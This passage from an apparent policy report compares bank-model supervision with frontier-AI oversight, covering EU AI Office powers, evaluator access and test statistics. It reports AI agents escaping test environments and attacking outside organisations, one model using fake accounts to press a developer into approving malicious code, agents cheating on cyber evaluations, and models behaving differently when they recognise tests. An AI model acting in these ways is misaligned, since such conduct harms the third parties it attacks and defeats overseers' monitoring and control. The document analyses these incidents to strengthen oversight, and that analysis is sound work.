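| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | – | – |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 10.8% | 43.9% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 4.1% | 61.6% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 1.4% | 76.4% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 0.4% | 86.9% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 0.1% | 93.4% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 97.0% |

A model that covers 98% of days produces twice as many exceptions as it should but still falls in the green zone almost 44% of the time. Raising the threshold rejects fewer correct models but accepts more bad ones. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* cites this trade-off as the reason for using three zones instead of a single pass mark.

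Small differences in coverage can also mean large monetary errors. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a model that covers 97% of days instead of 99% understates value at risk by about a fifth.

When a model's results fall in the amber zone, where it is uncertain whether the model is sound, the 1996 framework sensibly places the burden of proof on the bank, not the supervisor. The bank has to show that the model is sound or accept a higher capital requirement. In the red zone the increase is generally automatic, because a correct model would almost never have ten exceptions by chance.

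The calculation assumes that days are independent, but in a crisis they are not. Markets can become much more volatile within a week, and a model trained on calmer months may then fail on several days for the same reason. The Basel Committee recognised this but wanted supervisors to accept it as an excuse only in extraordinary circumstances.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 tested the people around the bank's model more than its mathematics. Traders in the London branch of the Chief Investment Office, which managed the bank's surplus deposits, built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Other traders called one of the London traders, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*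 (2013).

In January 2012 the office's value at risk went over its limit. At the end of the month the bank introduced a new model, and the office's measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not sold anything to reduce it. They were now back within the limit and had room to buy more, and the credit positions grew from $51 billion to $157 billion over the first three months of the year. In May the bank returned to the old model, which roughly doubled its published figure for the office's average risk in the first quarter.

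JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that the new model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied data between them by hand. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look calmer than they were. The model's author had never built a value-at-risk model before. The bank had a validation process, but its reviewers approved the model after only limited backtesting and offered little effective challenge.

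The OCC had examiners stationed at JPMorgan, and the bank's reports to them showed that the office had broken its risk limits hundreds of times. The examiners also knew about the new model. At the Senate hearing, OCC officials said they had concentrated on parts of the bank they thought riskier. Senator Carl Levin asked whether the new risk measurements should have been a red flag, and one official agreed, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also found that the OCC did not notice when some of the office's regular reports stopped arriving, and that JPMorgan had given it incomplete and misleading information.

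The bank's conduct only partly excuses the examiners, because they had material showing the most important clue, which was that measured risk had halved while the positions were growing. Someone needed to ask why, and a requirement to run the old and new models side by side for a few months would have made them do so. The case is strong evidence that access alone achieves little when nobody has the time or the duty to follow up an odd result. It is weaker evidence against continuing supervision in general, because losses that examiners prevent do not lead to Senate inquiries.

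### The ECB's review of internal models

When the ECB took over the supervision of the largest banks in 2014, it inherited internal models that national authorities had approved under differing standards. In 2016 it launched its targeted review of internal models to check that the models followed the rules and that banks' results differed only because their risks did.

Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019, covering credit risk, market risk and the risk that the other party to a financial contract fails to pay. The ECB (2021) reports more than 5,000 findings, or about 25 per investigation, and estimates that around a third had a material impact, for example on required capital. Banks could keep using their models, in some cases under restrictions. The ECB also ordered them to correct the faults by set deadlines, according to its 2021 press release.

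The ECB reported that the review added €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets over three years. At a minimum requirement of 8%, that means about €22 billion more capital. The increase fits the suspicion that banks' models tend to err in the banks' favour.

The findings also raise questions about earlier supervision, because supervisors had already approved these models. Approval may have been too easy, or the models may have become less accurate as markets and loans changed, which would be an argument for inspecting them repeatedly. Both explanations are probably partly true. However, the ECB was evaluating its own project, and higher capital requirements show only that the models became more cautious, not that they became more accurate. Outsiders saw only totals, so they cannot check whether a particular finding was right.

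The review took five years from launch to final results, though individual banks learned of faults in their own models sooner. A model of mortgage defaults may change little in five years, but frontier AI developers would have replaced their models several times.

### What carries over to frontier models

The practice of placing resident examiners in banks could be applied fairly directly to AI. A government could place a few examiners at each frontier developer, with a standing right to see internal test results, plans for new models and records of incidents. They would learn about a dangerous ability while the developer was still training the model, whereas AISI usually sees a model shortly before release. Burnham similarly suggests that independent experts might work inside AI companies.

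Such examiners would need to remember the London Whale. If a developer replaced a hard hacking test with a new one and then reported that its next model was less dangerous, the examiners should insist on running both tests on both models before accepting the claim. They would also need a way to escalate the matter if the developer refused.

Regulators could also require approval before an AI model is used, but they would find it harder to refuse. A bank whose model fails can use the standard formula instead, and the multiplier lets a supervisor respond in small steps. An AI developer whose model fails has no obvious alternative, so a regulator might hesitate to block a product on which the company has spent billions. The law could create an alternative by limiting the model to vetted customers, much as Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, or by requiring the developer to switch off the model's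 most dangerous tools. The rule for the amber zone would also transfer well, because it makes the company resolve doubts about its model.

Regulators mostly cannot use backtesting to assess the risk of catastrophes caused by AI. The Basel test works because every trading day provides a prediction and a result to compare, and there is no such series for AI catastrophes. Even for banks, the test reveals little about a once-in-fifty-years crash.

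Supporters of incident reporting reply that near misses can supply some of the missing results. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to report them. According to Simmons & Simmons, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain events, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight, get around safeguards or resist being shut down. The July episode in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face would presumably qualify.

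Reports like these would allow a rough backtest if developers made predictions first. Suppose a developer predicted that its agents would try to get around a restriction in one of every 100,000 tasks. Over a million tasks, a supervisor would expect about ten attempts. Thirty attempts would be strong evidence that the developer had misjudged its model, even if none of them did any harm.

The comparison is imperfect, because a trading loss appears in the accounts whether or not anyone looks for it, while a near miss is recorded only if someone notices it and decides that it counts. A developer with poor monitoring would report fewer incidents than a careful rival and look safer. The bill's penalties, up to $2 million for each day of a violation, would deter a company from hiding what it knew but would not make it monitor more closely. A partial remedy, suggested by the Basel rule on missing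 data, is to count unmonitored use against the developer.

It is also unclear how near misses relate to catastrophes. An agent that often violates small restrictions may never do anything worse, and a model that causes no problems in a million ordinary tasks may still help one skilled person build a weapon. Incident reports could therefore provide a fairly early check on a developer's claims about common failures, but checking its claims about the worst failures would still depend on evaluations and expert judgement.

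## One office that evaluates, investigates and fines

Testing and punishment are much less separate in the European Union's oversight of general-purpose AI than in the European Central Bank's oversight of banks' models. The EU AI Office can question a developer, test its model and prepare the case for a fine. It can also bring in outside experts when its own staff lack the skill or time.

### The case for a single office

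The main advantage is that evaluators don't have to hand their findings to another body. AISI can only report a dangerous ability and wait, whereas the AI Office can investigate further. Suppose an evaluator there finds that a model behaves well when it seems to recognise a test and badly when it does not. Her colleagues can demand the company's internal results to find out whether it saw the same thing. If the results show that the company knew and did nothing, the office has grounds for a case against it.

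The power to fine may also make informal talks more productive. A developer has good reason to answer an informal question when the official could repeat it under threat of a fine. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, and his clients knew throughout that period that the office would later be able to fine them.

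Outside experts help with the shortage of people who can test frontier models. The office doesn't need a permanent specialist for each danger if it can appoint a university biologist for one evaluation and a security researcher for the next. These experts also have reputations to protect outside the Commission, which gives them some reason to resist an official who wants a stronger conclusion than the tests support.

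The drawback is that the same institution chooses whom to investigate, gathers the evidence and judges it. Engineers may also talk less freely to someone who can fine their employer, but it is too early to tell.

### The office and its powers

The AI Office sits inside DG CONNECT, which also enforces the Digital Services Act. The Commission created it in early 2024 and planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists. Only some of them work on testing models. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler, and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

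The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it has no independent budget. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, did not create a yearly fee like the one large platforms pay towards their own supervision under the Digital Services Act. The Commission therefore has to weigh spending on testing frontier models against spending on its other work, including the AI Office's own work helping European companies develop and sell AI.

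Under the Act, all developers of general-purpose models must document their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The Commission can also add a model to this category if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Developers can follow an official code of practice or show that they comply in some other way.

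These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The fixed amount applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

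The Commission can escalate gradually before fining a company, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It first asks for information. If the company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine. The Commission can also evaluate the model or ask the company to take specific measures.

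### How an evaluation starts

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. The Office may check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has already demanded is insufficient. It may also investigate the systemic risks of the most capable models, and in that case the Act does not require it to demand information in writing first.

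On either ground, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March. Article 92 does not require a meeting for the consultation, so an urgent evaluation need not wait until March.

The office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional but useful, because an evaluator who knows what the company has already tried can avoid repeating it. If the office still wants to test the model, the Commission sends a request for access. According to the text published by the European Commission, the request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing.

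### What the Commission can demand

An implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 lists, in Article 2, the kinds of access the Commission may demand. The most limited is access through an API, the connection that customers' software uses to send questions to a model. The Commission may also demand access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while they are using it. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, and can go beyond that.

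The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so officials could not justify taking the weights to check a copyright policy. The developer must not obstruct the evaluation with technical constraints. The Commission can set minimum speeds, which stops a company from nominally complying with a connection so slow that the tests would take months.

Article 2 also lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions, train its next model to answer them well, and work out what the Commission suspected. The Commission can use this power only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

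But switching off the logs has disadvantages. Developers use them to notice when a model does something dangerous. If the Commission tested an AI agent's hacking ability with the company's logs switched off, its own evaluators would have to watch the agent and stop it if necessary. This is a practical problem, because AISI had to pause its riskiest cyber tests in 2026 after agents acted against real people. The evaluators would also need to keep careful records of their own, because the company could not otherwise check a result it wanted to dispute.

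### How outside experts get the work

Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to find evaluators. It can publish a call for applicants and keep a standing list of those it approves, appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly, or buy the work through public procurement. The list and the panel are the faster routes, because the Commission can appoint someone from either without another selection procedure.

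Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's recent ties to developers and any earlier evaluations they did for the Commission, though neither automatically disqualifies them. That flexibility is probably necessary, since AI companies are among the main customers for frontier model testing. Each expert must also declare any interests and protect business secrets.

The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify. This threshold prevents a company from delaying an evaluation with a series of weak complaints. It also makes the Commission's first check of the expert important, because a company with reasonable but incomplete evidence of bias is unlikely to get the expert removed.

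### The Scientific Panel

The largest group of experts already available is the AI Act's Scientific Panel, which has 60 members. The European Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, as announced in its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most are academics. The members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

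Members serve in a personal capacity and may not have a job or contract with a developer that could affect their independence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of them to come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, ECAT's parent, jointly provide the secretariat.

The panel mainly advises the office, helping it develop evaluation methods and decide which models carry systemic risk. It can also send the office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or has the characteristics of a systemic-risk model. An alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model or ask for changes, but does not oblige it to act.

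A qualified alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, which means at least 31 members when all 60 seats are full. Members can start preparing one at any time, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they might have to use their spare time to investigate a danger the office had overlooked. A member leading a task for the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if at least a third of the panel backs the request, but the AI Office can refuse it.

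The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. According to the European Commission, the meeting covered recent losses of control over models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The panel then contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. This was a substantial contribution to an enforcement inquiry and did not depend on an alert.

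No qualified alert is publicly known. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's questions and plans without mentioning one. The panel could have issued an alert in confidence, because the rules allow the secretariat to withhold opinions that contain business secrets. But it had little need to issue one about the summer's incidents, since the office was already investigating them.

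### The incidents of summer 2026

Two developers have disclosed that AI systems they were testing attacked outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

The Commission reacted on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. Senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

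The United Nations set up a separate group of 40 experts, which assessed the Hugging Face incident in September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The experts concluded that OpenAI's case showed more than neglect of basic cybersecurity. They were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Bengio co-chairs this group, so the two panels' views are not wholly independent.

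If poor security was the cause, a regulator needs to know whether the company has strengthened its test environment. If the training produced the behaviour, the regulator also needs to examine the training and the model, because a stronger environment would contain the next agent without making it less likely to try to escape.

### Who received which request

Reports disagree about when the Commission sent its first requests. Mätzler gives 24 August and describes a document titled "Simple request for information". A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent the requests that week.

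The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about safety and security, but did not name them. She added that the Commission had not written to everyone, because it was already in close contact with some developers. The Commission separately asked more than 30 AI companies about copyright. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, which is plausible.

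The August questions to advanced developers were fairly general. The Commission asked how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored a model once the public was using it.

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Further questions followed, some from the Scientific Panel, about every instance in which a model had breached containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk adds that the Commission also asked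 about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

| Date in 2026 | Recipients | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Some developers of the most advanced models, not officially named | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring of use |
| Same week | More than 30 AI companies | Copyright and training data |
| By 9 October | OpenAI and Anthropic | The summer's attacks |
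| After 9 October, reported by 24 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | All breaches of containment, effects in the EU, changes to safety practices, difficulty of monitoring |

Whether the incidents affected the EU matters legally, because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level". In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament said that AI systems attacked European computer systems during the incidents. The Commission was still asking the companies about this in the autumn.

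### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the AI Act applies to models that escape during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before release. Lawmakers had good reasons for these exclusions, since a university or small company could hardly experiment if every prototype needed the full set of documents.

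Zhang Ying's commentary on Huxiu applies this wording to the summer's incidents. The Act's duties fall on a "provider", meaning a company that places a model on the market under its own name. If a company was testing an unreleased model, it was not yet that model's provider, and the duties to assess the model's risks and report its accidents may not have applied. Zhang thinks legislators left this gap in the law because they pictured a finished product.

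The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of a systemic-risk model, as well as from its sale and use. Including "development" would have little effect if the duty began only on the day of release. The Commission could also reply that OpenAI and Anthropic were already providers of other powerful models, so they could not argue that the Act did not apply to them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

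OpenAI may also have weakened the argument for an exemption. An earlier Euractiv headline reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. A cautious company might do that without accepting that the law required it, but the notification does suggest that the company's lawyers saw a real possibility that the Act applied.

The Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This exception is of little help to the Commission because it concerns tests that a company deliberately carries out in the real world. The agents attacked real organisations, but neither company had planned for its agents to do so.

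The Commission would have a strong case that the duties applied if an agent ran on a model that customers could already use, or on a slightly altered version of one. Its case would be much weaker for an experimental model that the company never meant to release. The companies could also object that the July attacks took place after the duties began but before the Commission could impose fines for breaking them.

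The dispute also affects the power to run evaluations, because Article 92 allows the EU's AI Office to evaluate a "general-purpose AI model" and the same definition applies there. On the narrow reading, the office could not compel access to a model until it was on the market. AISI, which tests models by consent, could then get access to a dangerous model before the AI Office could compel it.

The Commission's own regulation suggests a broader reading, because it allows urgent interim measures that prevent a model from being made available on the market. Stan also describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. But a court might disagree, because the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to widen the Act. Legislators could close the gap more securely by explicitly including development in the law. Zhang notes that Illinois's AI safety law does this, although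 its main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys its model.

### Whether formal investigations have opened

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which its sources said could open in December or slip to January. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

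Article 5 of the July regulation lets the Commission demand information and evaluate models before opening proceedings, so the office did not need to wait for a formal case to test the two companies' models, provided that the Act covered them. Opening a case would add relatively little to the office's investigative powers, but it would show that the Commission was seriously considering a fine.

### Relying on the companies' own accounts

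The open letter objects that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about the computing power used in training or the results of safety tests. They call on the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

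The first enforcement test supports this objection so far. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the attacks, chose which documents to provide voluntarily and then answered the Commission's questions. If a company failed to notice one of its agents breaking out, it could honestly omit that incident from its response to the Commission's request for "all instances".

A company's account of an incident can be detailed and still leave out something important. OpenAI's 26 August report on the Hugging Face attack described several kinds of misbehaviour by the agents, but Zhang criticises it for avoiding the company's own safety culture. According to Zhang, security experts found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and allowed training to continue. An official who relied on the report alone might conclude that the model had surprised everyone and miss the more useful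 question of why nobody stopped the training.

The office can check a company's answers without running a test. It can compare them with what Hugging Face and the other victims recorded, and employees can use the new whistleblower channel. Developers also risk a fine if they supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These checks work best against deliberate lies, because a victim or an employee may recognise signs that an answer is false. They are less useful when the company has misunderstood its own model.

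An evaluation would fill only part of the gap. Testers could find out whether a current model still tries to leave a test environment, and whether the developer's new safeguards stop it. But officials need emails, incident logs and interviews to find out what managers knew in May, because testing the model can't reveal that. The Act's provisions on supervising general-purpose models, unlike the Digital Services Act, do not include a power to inspect a company's premises, so written requests will remain important even after the office starts testing models.

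No evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known. The spokesperson's statement in December suggests that none had taken place in the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. At its meeting on 23 November, the Scientific Panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, although the office's own staff may have been further ahead.

Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), published on 10 September, is the one report of direct access to a frontier model. The access seems to have concerned cybersecurity, and nothing indicates that the AI Office obtained it under Article 92. AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, the month the company announced it. The British have so far gained faster access through a good relationship with a developer than the EU has through the prospect of compulsion, though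 the Commission could not compel anyone until August.

It is too early to conclude that the AI Office cannot or will not run its own tests. By December it had held its powers for only four months, and Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model for compliance only after it finds the developer's information insufficient. The office had rejected the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered, but it was still reading their answers to its formal requests. The need to review this information first does not fully explain the delay, because the office could have used the other ground for an evaluation, investigating systemic risk, from the first day. A shortage of evaluators, doubts about the research exemption or a preference for cooperation could each explain the delay, but the Commission has not given its reasons.

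## What access a credible test needs

The access a tester needs depends on the question. Some questions about a frontier model require only an ordinary customer's account, while others require a special version of the model, a great deal of computing time or the company's internal emails. Defenders of testing institutes and defenders of enforcement bodies disagree about whether testers learn more when a developer cooperates voluntarily or when the law compels it to. AISI gets models by agreement and the EU AI Office can demand them, but comparing the two is of little use without knowing what a tester needs.

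### What each kind of access can show

Anyone can query the public product. If a tester gets past its safeguards and obtains instructions for an attack, other users could do the same, so the tester needs no further access to support the finding. A refusal is evidence about the safeguards, but not about what the model could do without them.

To measure what a model can do, testers need a version without safeguards. Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. Testing only Mythos 5 would not show how hard it is for the public to unlock the same abilities in Fable 5, so testers need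 both versions to judge the danger to the public.

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working on a problem, before its final answer. Logs record what an agent did, such as the commands it ran and the computers it contacted. Testers need both to interpret a score. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and without traces and logs, a model that cheated could get the same credit as one that solved the task. Logs can also reveal behaviour that no score covers. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, which is how AISI learned that its agents had acted against real people. Traces are less dependable than logs, because they may omit part of what led to the answer and a developer may supply only a summary.

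Access to a model's weights lets testers change the model themselves. They can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it (a short period of extra training) instead of trusting the developer to have switched off every safeguard. They can also check whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that the model seems to lack, and study the model's internal activity. Researchers can still interpret only part of that activity, so for now the weights are more useful for testing what a model can do than for explaining why it does it.

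Documents and staff can reveal what managers knew about an incident and which internal tests a company ran but left out of its report. Engineers can also tell testers which tools and instructions get the best performance from a model, which the testers might otherwise take weeks to discover.

| Access | Conclusion it can support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | The safeguards fail against a particular attack | What the model could do without safeguards |
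| Version without safeguards | The model has a dangerous ability under test conditions | How easily the public could use that ability |
| Reasoning traces and logs | How the model succeeded or failed, and whether it cheated | Causes that the trace leaves out |
| Weights | The ability stays absent after serious attempts to bring it out | What the company knew, and how people use the product |
| Documents and staff | What the company tested, knew and changed | Whether the company overlooked something |

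Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that queries are not enough in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), before the present institutions had their powers. Evaluators who can only send questions and read answers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their choice of inputs may bias the result. They may also misjudge which feature of an input caused an answer, because they do not know how the developer designed the model. The paper concluded that a rigorous audit may need access to the model's internals and to information about how the company built it.

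Two years later, their argument applies best to reassuring findings. By observing the model's behavior, AISI showed that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into AISI's Zero Energy network, and access to the weights would not have made that finding more convincing. A claim that the model could not break in would have needed much more support.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to give developers and outside evaluators a common vocabulary. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They use three levels of access taken from earlier research. At the lowest level, evaluators see only the model's outputs and basic documents. At the middle level, they can fine-tune the model and see some internal data, such as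 the probability it assigned to each possible next word. The highest level includes the weights, training data and the company's internal test results.

This scale mainly measures how much of the model's inner workings an evaluator can see. It is less useful for describing access to versions without safeguards. Such access may reveal nothing about the model's internals but matter more for testing its hacking ability than partial access to those internals would.

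The study's main contribution is to take developers' security concerns seriously without treating them as a reason to refuse access. It rates the power to change a model's internals as the riskiest form of access, because an intruder who stole an evaluator's login could remove safety controls or plant a hidden flaw. Reading the weights carries a high risk of theft, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Even queries carry some risk, because a competitor can train an imitation on the answers. Hurel and colleagues recommend protections such as logins that expire automatically and secure environments where testers can use the weights but nobody can export them.

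Google supported the study, which covers private companies and independent researchers but not regulators. Its risk ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. The study also recommends that developers and evaluators log and review evaluators' sessions. This would help to detect theft, but it would conflict with the European Commission's power to have a developer's logging switched off. An independent third party could perhaps keep the logs, but that party would also have to be secure.

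### How many attempts a rare failure takes

Access to the right version is of little use if testers cannot run it often enough. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent tasks without breaking a rule. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 attempts without a failure is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, and any higher rate would make it even less likely. Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean attempts at about 1%. For *n* clean attempts, the bound is the failure rate *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is very close to 3/*n* when *p* is small.

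To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 attempts in total.

| Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) | Attempts needed with no failures | Attempts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
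| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A failure rate of one in 10,000 is not an especially demanding standard, since an agent that performed a million tasks a day would still fail 100 times a day. Yet testing for it can be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and 30,000 runs at that price would cost about $5 million. If each run took 15.4 hours, about 640 would have to run at once to finish in 30 days. Short tasks cost far less, but they give an agent fewer opportunities to go wrong.

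Small tests can miss even fairly common failures. In the evaluation that led to its security incident, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of those runs, or about 8%. In one case Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). At the same rate, AISI would have had a 43% chance of seeing no unsanctioned action if it had run the challenge ten times.

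The calculation also assumes that the attempts resemble real use. Suppose an agent breaks the rules in half of the tasks where a restriction blocks its way, and restrictions block 2% of its real tasks. Its true failure rate is 1%. If the testers' tasks contain no such restrictions, the agent could complete 30,000 of them without breaking a rule. The testers would then report a failure rate below one in 10,000, when the real rate is a hundred times higher. Running another million tasks of the same kind would increase their confidence without correcting the error.

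Repeating one task 300 times has a similar weakness, because it provides good evidence about that task but very little about others. The formula is even less suitable for deliberate attacks, because an attacker does not pick requests at random and can reuse and share any request that works.

Anthropic's figures show how strongly a failure rate can depend on the test set-up. Its simulations found severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 and about 30% with its successor, Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company warned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour, so although the fall is an improvement in those simulations, nobody should expect Mythos 5.1 to do severe harm in 30% of its ordinary work. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

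Testers can make their tasks more realistic if they know what customers ask a model to do, how long its agents work and which tools those agents use. This information is in the developer's usage logs, which an outsider with only a copy of the model does not have. A sample of those logs, with customers' personal details removed, could therefore be more useful than the model's weights in testing for rare failures.

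### The test-budget finding

Testers also need enough computing power. AI companies measure a model's work in tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. Most evaluations stop an agent after a set number of tokens to keep costs down and make results comparable. According to AISI, this limit used to do little harm, because many models got stuck early and extra tokens rarely changed the result.

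In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that tests run under the usual token limits now miss a good deal of models' ability. The institute gave models increasing token budgets on its narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained hacking problems. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. On a longer simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million.

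AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Someone who read only the result for the lower budget would have greatly underestimated what the models could do.

The token budget also affected how fast models appeared to improve, because newer models made better use of extra tokens than older ones. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A government could therefore underestimate how fast the danger was growing even if it tested every new model in the same way.

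The pattern does not hold for every subject. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, all the models stopped improving within their usual computing budgets. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. The time-horizon estimates also come only from cyber tasks, and human working time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. But hacking is one of the abilities governments most want to measure, and tests of it are especially likely to mislead if they use little computing power.

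A developer can therefore grant access to a model and still prevent a good test, even unintentionally, by limiting the number of tokens or allowing only a few days. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A tester who reports that a model failed should state the budget and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped, because a score that was still rising is only a minimum for what the model can do.

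### What testers obtained in 2026

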